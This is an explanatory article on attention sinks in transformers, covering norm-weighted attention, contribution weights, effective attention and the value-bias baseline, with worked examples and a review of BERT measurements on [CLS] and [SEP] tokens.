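# Norm-weighted attention and the small contributions of heavily attended special tokens

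## How attention mixes tokens, and what an attention map shows

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks in a language model, or small patches of an image in a vision model. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. The network holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and revises it layer by layer. Attention is the step that uses the vectors of other tokens to revise each token's vector. Each attention unit, or head, gives every token a share of its attention, and researchers often plot these shares as an attention map to see which words a model connects. In many maps, a few tokens with little meaning, such as a separator mark or the first token, receive most of the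 attention. A large share doesn't necessarily mean a large influence, because the head multiplies each share by a vector that can be very small in magnitude.

### One attention head, step by step

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It begins as a learned vector for the token. Each layer then adds the outputs of its attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by the output of an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Only the heads carry information from one position to another. Apart from some rescaling, no component overwrites the stream, so a head that leaves a token unchanged must add a vector close to zero.

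Suppose a head is updating token i. It multiplies the residual stream at i by a learned matrix to get a query vector, and multiplies the stream at each token j by another matrix to get a key vector. The dot product of query and key is a score, which is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Vaswani and colleagues divide each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key, since they suspected that very large scores would leave training with almost no gradient to follow. An operation called softmax then turns the scores s into attention weights a:

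a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

With three tokens that score 2, 1 and 0, the weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A third matrix produces a value vector v from each token. The head multiplies every value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results. In the original transformer this sum had 64 entries and the residual stream had 512, so a fourth matrix, the output projection W, converts the sum to the size of the stream, and the layer adds it there. Because matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, it makes no difference whether the head projects before or after adding up:

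output(i) = (Σⱼ a(i, j) vⱼ) W = Σⱼ a(i, j) f(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) = vⱼ W

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) uses the second form, which gives each token its own term. In each term, the attention weight multiplies f(x), the transformed value vector.

Elhage and colleagues conclude from this algebra that a head's queries and keys determine which tokens it takes information from, while its value matrix and output projection determine what information it takes and how it writes that information to the output. A raw attention map, which is the table of attention weights alone, therefore shows only the effect of the queries and keys.

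In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, every token can attend to every other token. Generative models, which predict the next token, use a causal mask to stop each token from attending to later ones. The mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, while all later tokens can attend to it.

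### Why a head cannot withhold its attention

An exponential is always positive, so softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero, and the weights for each updated token sum to 1. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 100 from all three scores in the example leaves them at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Uniformly low scores therefore cannot indicate that nothing in the text is relevant; equal scores spread the attention evenly, however low they are. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, used this to explain heavily attended tokens: when a query matches no token well, its attention must still go to some of them. The constraint comes from softmax, not from attention itself. ReLU attention, which *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) uses for comparison, does not have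 it.

A head can still produce an output near zero, either because its weighted vectors cancel one another or because it puts nearly all its weight on a token whose transformed value vector is near zero. When one token holds almost all the weight, the others have too little to offset it. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that, for value vectors of bounded size, the output can then be near zero only if that token's own vector is near zero.

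### Special tokens

BERT's input format adds special tokens that don't stand for words in the text. [CLS] goes at the start and [SEP] at the end, with another [SEP] between two separate texts. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes BERT's two training tasks: filling in hidden words, and judging whether the second half of an input actually followed the first half in the source. [SEP] marks the boundary between the two halves in the second task. In a classification task, BERT's decision comes from the final vector at [CLS], as *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) points out.

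Generative models often have a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, note that Llama and Mistral models start every sequence with one, whereas Qwen and Pythia models do not. According to Xiao and colleagues, however, the developers of Llama-2 inserted its BOS token before they cut the training text into chunks, so most chunks began with a more or less random token. The first token is therefore not always the BOS token, and a model may respond to the position, to the token's identity, or to both.

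### The vertical stripe

An attention map has one row for each token that the head updates and one column for each token it can attend to, with darker cells for larger weights. The weights in each row sum to 1. If a head always attends to the previous token, the dark cells form a diagonal. If most positions attend to the same token, the dark cells form a vertical stripe. In generative models, this stripe is usually in the leftmost column, which is the first token's.

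The stripes can be very dark. If a head spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens, each would get less than 1 percent. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to that length and found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80 percent of attention went to BOS in a typical prompt to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Xiao and colleagues averaged the attention maps of Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences and found that recent tokens were favoured in the two lowest layers and the first token dominated throughout the layers above.

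Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. From here on, the term means any token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many positions, whatever its function. Researchers quantify "disproportionate" in different ways. Fesser and colleagues' formal definition requires every position in some set to give the sink a weight of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number the researcher chooses. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the weight that a head gives the first token and count the head as having a sink if the average exceeds 0.3. Under this looser standard, a head with a sink can still give most of its attention to other tokens, so finding sinks in 90 percent of heads does not mean that sinks receive 90 percent of the attention.

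Some definitions of a sink include its function. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, treats the mismatch between high attention and low information as the essential property of a sink. This definition describes many known cases well, but it assumes an answer to what sinks do, and it would exclude a heavily attended token that turned out to carry useful information.

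### Why so much attention to so little meaning

A token can draw heavy attention for reasons other than its meaning. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found a sink at the first token in 99 percent of heads on ordinary text and in 91 percent on sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, the model still attended heavily to those positions.

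Yet the same tokens are hard to remove. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book while keeping only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens alongside the 1,020 most recent gave a perplexity of 5.40, and replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60. Because the test removes the sink's keys along with its values, it doesn't prove that the sink adds anything vital to the output. Removing a sink from the softmax sum shifts its share of attention to the remaining tokens, whose vectors then enter the output at many times their usual weight. This would raise perplexity even if the sink's value vector were zero.

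There are three possible readings of the stripe. On the informative-token reading, the sink matters as the map suggests, because its vector carries information about the text that the attending tokens use. For example, [SEP] might collect a summary of its passage that other heads then use.

According to the no-op interpretation, a head attends to the sink when its function doesn't apply to the current token. For example, a head that links pronouns to their nouns has no link to make at a comma. Its attention weights must still sum to one, but if training has produced a token with a near-zero value vector, the head can attend to that token and leave the residual stream almost unchanged. Clark and colleagues suggested this for [SEP] in 2019.

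According to the shared-vector reading, the sink adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it. This vector may stay the same from one text to the next, in which case it works like a constant built into the layer. It may also vary with the text, in which case this reading overlaps with the informative-token one. In a toy task that Fesser and colleagues built, for example, the sink passed one token's content to every position. The shared vector can also be short. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes sink values as a bias added across all token outputs and argues that a low norm (the length of the vector) does not make them irrelevant.

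Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) argue in *Contribution Weights* that sinks in generative models actively oppose the direction of the other tokens' vectors. The head's output would then be small because the sink cancels part of what the other tokens contribute, so the sink would not be a passive no-op. Fesser and colleagues found more than one kind of sink in a single pretrained vision transformer.

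All of these produce the same stripe in the attention map. They differ in the length and direction of the vector the attended token contributes, in whether that vector changes with the text, and in how altering it affects the model's predictions.

The neglect of that vector also bears on an older dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights in text classifiers agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. They could also substitute very different weights without changing the result. For one hostile film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the model's output at 0.01, firmly negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention offers one possible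 explanation among others, and that Jain and Wallace had altered weights one review at a time without showing that any trained model would produce them. They then trained such a model and used its weights to guide a simpler classifier of film reviews. The classifier scored 0.70 (on F1, where 1 is perfect), against 0.91 with the ordinary learned weights, so the learned weights did hold usable information about which words count. Most of this debate concerned recurrent networks with a single attention step, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes, so its results do not transfer directly to a transformer with hundreds of heads. But a transformer's weights face the same doubt because they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a piece of length 0.08 to the output, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds a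 piece of length 0.2, so the second token contributes more even though the attention map ranks it lower.

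## How to weight attention by value norms, and what the number leaves out

A head's output is a sum of terms a(i, j) f(xⱼ), one for each token, so the length of each term shows how large a piece that token adds. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring attention by this length. Written out in full, their transformed value vector is

f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here x is the vector that the head receives for a token, W_V is the value matrix and W_O is the output projection. The value bias b_V is a learned constant that some models add to every value vector.

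Norm-weighted attention is ‖a(i, j) f(xⱼ)‖, the Euclidean norm of one term in the attention sum. Attention weights are never negative, so this equals the weight times the norm of the transformed value vector, a(i, j) ‖f(xⱼ)‖.

The vector f(xⱼ) does not depend on which token the head is updating. Within one head, norm weighting therefore multiplies each column of the attention map by a single number, so a sink with a short vector fades along its whole column. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, each layer normalizes the residual stream to a standard scale before reading it. Because xⱼ is this normalized vector, a token with an enormous residual vector doesn't automatically get a large f(xⱼ).

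Suppose a head attends to a sink and two words, and that its vectors have only two entries. (In BERT-base they have 768.)

| Token | Attention weight | f(x) | Weighted vector | Norm | Share of summed norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.80 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.08, 0) | 0.08 | 14% |
| Word A | 0.15 | (2, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 | 52% |
| Word B | 0.05 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.20) | 0.20 | 34% |

The head's output is the sum of the weighted vectors, (0.22, 0.20). The sink has 80 percent of the attention but only 14 percent of the summed norms, while word B, barely visible in the attention map, adds a vector more than twice as long as the sink's. Norm-weighted attention is a length, so the percentages in the last column come from dividing each norm by the sum of the norms. Two heads can give a token the same percentage even if one of them adds vectors a hundred times longer.

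### Before or after the output projection

Elhage and colleagues used a similar measure to display attention heads in a small two-layer model without MLP blocks. Their "value-weighted attention pattern" multiplies each attention weight by the norm of the value vector before the output projection. They preferred it to the raw attention pattern because a head sometimes attends to a default token when nothing matches its query, and that token's value vector is small. They credit Kobayashi and colleagues with the same approach, but the two measures can give different numbers.

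The output projection can change the shares because it usually stretches some directions more than others, rather than scaling every norm by the same factor. Suppose that in the example it shrinks the first entry to a tenth and leaves the second unchanged. The value vectors before the projection were then (−1, 0) for the sink, (20, 0) for word A and (0, 4) for word B. Their weighted norms are 0.8, 3.0 and 0.2, which gives the sink a 20 percent share. Word B's share is 5 percent before the projection and 34 percent after it.

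The norm before the projection also depends on how the product W_V W_O is split into two matrices, which is arbitrary. Only the product affects what the head writes, so multiplying W_V by any invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse can change the lengths of the value vectors without changing the model's behaviour. The documentation of *transformer_lens.weight_processing*, a module in the TransformerLens library for studying the internals of language models, describes an optional step that rewrites the two matrices so that W_O rotates vectors without stretching them. The norms before and after the projection then agree. Without such a step, the norm of f(x) is the safer measure, since refactoring the two matrices cannot change it.

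### Several heads at once

To find what a layer as a whole takes from token j, Kobayashi and colleagues add up that token's weighted vectors over the heads h and only then take the norm:

‖Σₕ aₕ(i, j) fₕ(xⱼ)‖

The sum of the separate norms is at least as large as the norm of the combined vector, and usually larger, because vectors that point in different directions partly offset one another. If one head contributes (−0.08, 0) from the sink and a second contributes (0, 0.06), the norms sum to 0.14, but the combined vector (−0.08, 0.06) has a norm of 0.10. If the second head contributes (0.08, 0) instead, the norms sum to 0.16, but the combined norm is zero.

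The combined norm measures how much the layer as a whole writes from a token. It can be small even when individual heads contribute a lot, because their outputs may cancel, so checking whether each head contributes little requires the per-head norms. Kobayashi and colleagues used the combined norm to match source words with their translations in a German-to-English model. For their layer-by-layer results on BERT, they averaged the norms of the 12 heads, so those results don't reflect any cancellation between heads.

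### Direction and cancellation

In the example, the three norms sum to 0.58, but the output's length is only 0.30. This is partly because the two words' vectors are at right angles, and partly because the sink's vector points in the opposite direction from word A's. Without the sink's term, the output would be (0.30, 0.20), with a length of 0.36, so the sink shortens it by almost a fifth.

The sink's norm does not depend on the direction of its vector. With f = (0.1, 0), the sink would lengthen the output to 0.43 and still have 14 percent of the summed norms. If a head adds (1, 0) from one word and (−1, 0) from another, a norm-weighted map shows two strong contributions, although they cancel and the head leaves the residual stream unchanged. Neither a small norm on the sink nor large norms elsewhere are therefore enough to determine whether the head is performing a no-op.

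To include direction, Cunningham and Muça Cirone project each weighted vector onto the output. Write o for the head's output at position i. The contribution weight of token j is

c(i, j) = ⟨o, a(i, j) f(xⱼ)⟩ / ‖o‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. Because the weighted vectors sum to o, their dot products with o sum to ‖o‖², and the contribution weights sum to 1. A positive value means that the token's vector pushes along the direction of the output, a negative value means that it pushes against it, and a value near zero means that it is roughly perpendicular. The formula splits into three factors:

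c(i, j) = a(i, j) × (‖f(xⱼ)‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, f(xⱼ))

The three quantities are the attention weight, the value vector's norm relative to the output's norm, and the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

| Token | Attention weight | Relative norm | Cosine | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.80 | 0.34 | −0.74 | −0.20 |
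| Word A | 0.15 | 6.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Word B | 0.05 | 13.45 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The sink's contribution is about −20 percent. If its vector were (0.1, 0), with the same norm, its contribution would be about 16 percent, so the sign distinguishes two cases that the norm does not. The measure can also be applied to a whole layer, where o is the combined output of all the heads and the contribution weights sum to 1 across all heads and tokens. A token can then contribute positively to its own head's output but negatively to the layer's.

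Cunningham and Muça Cirone sampled pairs of tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and found that direction varies a great deal, with cosines spread around an average of almost exactly zero (0.012). The three factors were only weakly correlated with one another, so none can substitute for another. The product of weight and relative norm accounted for 58 percent of the variance in contribution weights for tokens after the first, but only 16 percent for the first token. These figures show how far a norm-based ranking departs from a projection-based one, but they can't be used to judge which is right, because the contribution weight includes the cosine by definition. Judging that requires deletion tests, in which Cunningham and Muça Cirone report an advantage for contribution weights.

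They also object to a measure by Ferrando and colleagues that scores each token by the distance between its vector and the output. Distance has no sign, so the measure does not distinguish vectors that reinforce the output from vectors that oppose it, and the distances do not add up to a meaningful total.

Contribution weights also have drawbacks, which matter most for heads that do little. The formula divides by the squared length of the output, so it is undefined when the output is zero and unstable when the output is near zero. If two tokens add (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0), the output is (0.1, 0) and their contribution weights are 10 and −9. These weights are correct as shares of the output but don't measure its size, so identifying no-ops also requires the output's norm.

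A token with a contribution weight of zero can still affect the output. Suppose one token adds (0, 1) and another adds (1, −1). The output is (1, 0), and the first token's contribution weight is zero because its vector is perpendicular to that output. Without the first token, the output would be (1, −1), which points in a different direction.

### Effective attention

*On Identifiability in Transformers* offers a different correction, which keeps the attention weights except for the part that cannot affect the output. A value vector in BERT has 64 entries, so the transformed value vectors of one head span at most 64 dimensions. If the text has more than 64 tokens, some of these vectors must be linear combinations of others, so some changes to the weights leave the head's output exactly the same.

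In the example, adding 20 units of weight to the sink and 1 unit to word A doesn't change the output, since 20 × (−0.1) + 1 × 2 = 0. All such changes make up the left null space of the matrix T, whose rows are the vectors f(xⱼ). For n tokens, the dimension of this space is n minus the rank of T, which is the number of linearly independent rows. In BERT, each head's T has rank at most 64, so a 128-token passage leaves at least 64 independent ways to change a head's weights without changing its output.

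Some of those alterations produce valid attention weights. The changes must sum to zero to keep the total at 1, which removes at most one dimension from the space of possible changes. They must also leave no weight negative, and small enough changes satisfy this because softmax makes every weight strictly positive. Infinitely many attention maps can therefore give the same output from the same vectors, but the head may not be able to produce all of them. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition that the head's own attention computation can produce the alternative weights. This condition is stricter because queries and keys also have a limited number of entries.

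Effective attention is the attention weights minus their projection onto the null space. Equivalently, it is the set of weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that gives the same output. In the example, (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) becomes about (−0.005, 0.110, 0.050), which still produces (0.22, 0.20). The sink's weight is now close to zero, and word A's has dropped from 0.15 to 0.11, mainly because the sink had been cancelling part of word A's vector. Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1.

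This procedure removed BERT's peak of attention to [SEP] in the middle layers and a similar peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12, when tested on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Effective attention differed more from raw attention in longer passages because the null space is larger for them.

Kobayashi and colleagues replied that the correction depends on the length of the input. Below 64 tokens, the null space in BERT normally contains only the zero vector, so effective attention is identical to raw attention and a sink with a near-zero vector keeps its full weight. Norm-weighted attention differs from the raw weights at any length. They also described the correction as binary, because it either cancels weight or leaves it alone and doesn't reflect how strongly f scales each token.

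If the vectors in the example gain a third entry, zero for the two words and 0.001 for the sink, they become independent. Any change to the weights then changes the output, so the sink's effective weight jumps from −0.005 back to 0.80, while its norm-weighted attention remains 0.08. Effective attention identifies weight that has exactly no effect, but the claim about sinks is that their weight has little effect. The two often coincide on long inputs, but a finding that rests on effective attention alone should not carry over to short ones.

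### Small relative to what?

All these measures treat the zero vector as the point at which a token contributes nothing. In a model with value and output biases, that point is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Choose any constant vector c, add it to every f(x) in a head, and subtract it from the layer's output bias b_O. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the head's contribution changes by exactly c:

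Σⱼ a(i, j) (f(xⱼ) + c) + (b_O − c) = Σⱼ a(i, j) f(xⱼ) + b_O

The model still computes the same function, but every norm can change. The shift has to come from the value bias, so c must be a vector that the head's output projection can produce. The table shows the example under two such shifts, with the output bias initially zero.

| Constant added to every f(x) | New f(x) of the sink | Sink's share of summed norms | Sink's contribution weight | Sink's effective attention |
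|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.1, 0) | 14% | −20% | −0.005 |
| (0.1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | (−1.1, 0) | 71% | 106% | 0.36 |

All three rows have the same attention weights, and in each the layer adds (0.22, 0.20) to the residual stream. But norm weighting makes the sink look anywhere from irrelevant to dominant, depending on where the model stores a constant.

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, prove that the value bias passes through attention unchanged, whatever the weights are. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) notes that GPT-2's value biases can therefore be merged into its output biases. The constant they add still matters. When Namazifar and colleagues replaced the value biases in a version of RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, with random numbers between −5 and 5, its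 accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 96 to 49 percent, about what guessing would give. They did not adjust the output bias to compensate, so the combined effect of the two biases changed, and the model depends only on that combined effect.

Researchers treat the value bias differently. Kobayashi and colleagues include it in f(x). TransformerLens by default moves all the value biases into the output bias, on the grounds that they add a constant whichever tokens a head attends to and that it makes no difference which head they belong to. Norms computed after this step measure x W_V W_O without the bias, so they may differ from those given by Kobayashi and colleagues' formula for the same model and text.

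Models without a value bias can still be affected, because many normalization layers add a learned constant that passes through the value matrix and acts as a value bias. When TransformerLens processes GPT-Neo, whose attention layers have no value bias, it creates one to hold that constant. In a model with no such constants, zero is at least the baseline the architecture supplies, but an analyst can still rewrite the head's output as c plus a weighted sum of f(x) − c.

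The shift doesn't change the difference between two tokens' vectors or the layer's total output, including the bias. In the example, f(A) − f(sink) is (2.1, 0) in every row of the table, so moving a tenth of the attention from the sink to word A always changes the output by (0.21, 0). If the head put all its attention on the sink, the layer would add (−0.1, 0) in every row. This output is a better test of whether attention to a sink is a no-op than the norm of the sink's vector, because it measures the actual change to the residual stream. In a layer with several heads, it has to include all of them, since they share one output bias.

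The shift also makes the no-op and shared-vector readings harder to distinguish. In a generative model that starts every text with a BOS token, that token can attend only to itself, so each head computes the same f(BOS) for every text. Setting c = −f(BOS) makes the sink's vector exactly zero and moves it into the output bias as a constant. A head with a long but fixed BOS vector is therefore functionally the same as a head with a zero BOS vector in a layer with a different bias. No single constant can cancel a [SEP] vector that varies with the text.

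The variant of effective attention in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) avoids the problem by removing only the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and also sums to zero. Adding a constant to every f(x) doesn't change which part meets both conditions, so the result is the same under any baseline, and the weights still sum to 1. In the example, no part of the three weights meets both conditions, so the sink keeps its 80 percent. *On Identifiability in Transformers* had considered this variant but rejected it because it doesn't remove all the weight that has no effect on the output.

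Every measure so far compares tokens within a head or layer, but the layer adds its result to the residual stream, the vector that the updated token already has. If that vector is 3 units long, the example head's whole output is a tenth as long. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) extends the norm-based method to include this vector and the normalization that follows the addition in BERT. Normalization subtracts the average entry of a vector, divides by the standard deviation of its entries and rescales the result. Since every term in the sum is divided by the same number, the output still separates exactly into one piece per token plus a constant.

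They then compared the length of what a token receives from all other tokens with the length of what it keeps of itself, and expressed the first as a percentage of the two together. For BERT-base on Wikipedia text, averaged over tokens and layers, the result depended heavily on what the calculation included:

| What the calculation includes | Average share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
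| Norm-weighted attention | 85.2% |
| Norms and the token's existing vector | 22.3% |
| Norms, the existing vector and normalization | 18.8% |

Norm weighting alone thus corrects only a small part of the overestimate. Most of the correction comes from counting the token's existing vector, which is much longer than what attention adds. An earlier method, by Abnar and Zuidema, assumed that attention and the existing vector count equally, which gives a share of 48.6 percent. The full calculation gave 16.2 percent for RoBERTa-base and 37 percent for BERT-tiny, which has far fewer layers. *GlobEnc* (2022) later extended the calculation to the whole layer. The full calculation covers only a single attention block, so a share of 18.8 percent in each block can still build up over BERT-base's 12 layers.

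## Measurements in BERT: [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation

The finding that heavily attended special tokens contribute little began with two studies of BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. In 2019, Clark and colleagues described the attention patterns of these 144 heads and proposed that attention to [SEP] is a no-op. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues reran BERT-base on the text that Clark and colleagues had released and measured the vectors that the attention weights multiply.

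### Where the attention goes

Clark and colleagues analysed BERT's attention on about 1,000 segments of Wikipedia, each containing two consecutive paragraphs and therefore two [SEP] tokens. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS], those in the middle layers to [SEP], and those in the deepest layers to periods and commas. In layers 6 to 10, the two [SEP] tokens received more than half of the attention, over 30 times the 1/64 they would get if attention were spread evenly. Clark and colleagues noted that [CLS] and [SEP] appear in every input and that BERT's training never masks them, while periods and commas are the most common tokens after "the".

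Clark and colleagues considered the possibility that [SEP] gathers information about its segment for other heads to read, and gave two reasons for doubting it. First, a token that collects a summary should attend broadly over the text, but when a head updates [SEP], more than 90 percent of its attention goes to that [SEP] or the other one. The second reason came from heads with a recognizable grammatical function, such as head 8-10 (the tenth head of layer 8), in which the direct object of a verb attends to the verb. On newspaper text, this head identified the correct verb for 86.8 percent of direct objects, compared with 40.0 percent for always choosing the word two places to the left. Words that are not nouns have no such verb to attend to, and in this head they mostly attend to [SEP]. This led Clark and colleagues to speculate that [SEP] serves as "a sort of 'no-op'".

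The first argument relies on raw attention weights, a weakness that norm weighting later exposed. If the words' vectors were nine times as long as those of the [SEP] tokens, the tenth of the attention that goes to words would add as much length as the nine tenths that goes to [SEP] tokens, and [SEP] could still be collecting information from the text. The behaviour of head 8-10 is better evidence, because it links attention to [SEP] with cases where the head's function doesn't apply. But this is a qualitative observation about a few heads whose function is easy to name. Most of the 144 heads have no known function, so nobody can identify the cases where it doesn't apply.

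Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, thought that some of these vertical stripes might fall on linguistically important words, particularly after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). They fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five patterns. Simple vertical stripes made up 30 percent of this sample. They then trained a classifier on the labelled maps and used it to sort many more. Depending on the task, it put between 32 and 61 percent in the irregular category that might reflect grammar or meaning.

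To find out which tokens caused the stripes in BERT's attention maps, Kovaleva and colleagues added up each head's attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects, negation words and the special tokens. The stripes came almost entirely from [CLS] and [SEP]. A few heads did attend more to nouns, direct objects or negations after fine-tuning, but these weights were negligible compared with those of the special tokens. On every task, earlier layers favoured [CLS] and later layers favoured [SEP], and the researchers concluded that the stripes come from BERT's pre-training.

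They also replaced the attention of individual heads with equal weights for every token, so that an altered head can't favour [SEP] and instead averages the value vectors of the whole text. Altering some heads lowered performance, while altering others raised it, by up to 1.2 percentage points on a paraphrase task. Altering the whole first layer raised the score on an entailment task by 3.2 points. These results show that BERT can do without many learned attention patterns, but they are a poor test of the no-op idea because they don't separate heads that rely on [SEP] from the rest.

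Other researchers left the special tokens out of their analysis, which *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, describes as a common choice in studies of attention. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to look for grammar, but it can mislead. A head that puts 95 percent of its attention on [SEP] still has a most-attended word among those that share the remaining 5 percent, and once [SEP] is excluded, that word looks like the main target of the head's attention.

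### How long the vectors are

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the norm of f(x) for every token in every head, using 992 segments averaging 122 tokens each. They measured the spread of the norms by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged 0.22 across the heads, so norms typically fell within about 22 percent of their head's mean. The most variable head, the fourth in layer 2, had a coefficient of 0.37 and norms from 0.96 to 12.66.

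Most of this spread comes from the transformation, not from the length of its input vectors. Each layer of BERT ends with a normalization step, so the input vectors have similar lengths, with an average coefficient of variation of 0.12. The transformation stretches some directions more than others. Kobayashi and colleagues examined one randomly chosen head per layer, and in each, the largest stretch was at least 1.8 times the smallest. The value matrix also reduces each vector from 768 entries to 64, which discards some directions. If most of a token's input vector lies in those directions, its value vector can be short even when the input vector is long. The same token can have a long value vector in another head that keeps those directions.

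The same team had published an earlier version of the study in Japanese, *ベクトル⻑に基づく自己注意機構の解析* (小林, 栗林 and colleagues, 2020). They pooled the vectors of all 144 heads and found an average norm of 5.15, with a range from 0.10 to 18.64. The input vectors had an average norm of 19.93, so a head that put all its attention on a typical token would add a vector about a quarter as long as the updated token's existing vector.

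To compare token types, Kobayashi and colleagues summed the weighted norms within each type and averaged the sums over the heads of a layer, in both the Japanese and English versions of their paper. From about layer 5, [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas together received more than half of the attention, but the ordinary tokens had a far larger total weighted norm. In the Japanese version, the researchers described the special tokens as a kind of rubbish bin for attention, and in the English version they took the result as support for the no-op interpretation.

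These are totals for each type of token. They are the right comparison for judging what a head's output consists of, but they don't show that a [SEP] token contributes less than a typical word. An average segment has one [CLS], two [SEP] tokens, about 10 periods and commas, and about 109 other tokens. Suppose a head gives 50 percent of its attention to the two [SEP] tokens, whose vectors have length 1, and 40 percent to the 109 other tokens, whose vectors have length 5. The [SEP] tokens then add 0.5 in total and the others 2.0, but each [SEP] adds 0.25, while each of the others adds 0.018 on average.

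Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether higher weights tend to occur with shorter vectors. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the cases have the same order on both quantities and −1 if the orders are opposite.

| Token type | Average number per segment | Correlation between attention weight and norm of f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 2 | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | 1 | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | about 10 | −0.25 |
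| All others | about 109 | −0.06 |

The paper is inconsistent about which variables it correlates. Its table lists the weight and the norm of f(x), but its appendix lists the weight and the weighted norm, each averaged over the tokens that the head updates. A negative correlation with the weighted norm would mean that [SEP] adds less in absolute terms the more attention it gets, because its short vectors more than cancel the high weights. The evidence favours the table. The Japanese version reports identical figures and explicitly names the weight and the norm of f(x). The 17,443,296 cases for [CLS] also fit the table, since they match 992 segments times 144 heads times about 122 updated tokens; averaging over the updated tokens would have left only 142,848.

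Within one head and one text, a [SEP] token has the same vector whichever token the head is updating, so the correlation of −0.69 between attention weight and vector norm mainly reflects differences between heads. Heads that attend strongly to [SEP] tend to have a short vector for it, and heads that give it little weight tend to have a longer one. We would expect this if each head learned its own way of adding little to the token it updates. But some heads have longer vectors for all tokens, and the pooled correlation doesn't correct for that. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how short the vectors are, and it would be just as negative if the norm fell only from 5 to 4 as the weight rose.

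### What small gradients and small norms can establish

Clark and colleagues had supported their proposal with a different measurement, the gradient of BERT's error on hidden words with respect to each attention weight. This gradient measures how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. From layer 5, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] become very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's output.

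The norms explain much of this result. Let g(i) be the gradient of the error L with respect to the head's output at token i. Because the output is a weighted sum, the gradient for a single weight is

∂L/∂a(i, j) = g(i) · f(xⱼ)

The gradient's size is at most ‖g(i)‖ ‖f(xⱼ)‖, so it must be small if f(xⱼ) is short enough. The gradients from 2019 and the norms from 2020 are therefore not fully independent evidence. A small gradient doesn't imply that f(xⱼ) is short, because the gradient is also small if f(xⱼ) is long but perpendicular to g(i), or if the head's output at that position hardly affects the prediction.

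This gradient also treats each weight as if it could change alone. In a real head, attention that leaves [SEP] has to go elsewhere. If a small amount δ moves from [SEP] to word k, the error changes by approximately

δ g(i) · (f(xₖ) − f(x_SEP))

When the [SEP] vector is near zero, this is close to δ g(i) · f(xₖ), which can be large. The no-op interpretation predicts that moving attention to words should often do harm, because the head would then add material that is not useful to the model. On its own, a small gradient for [SEP] neither confirms nor contradicts this prediction.

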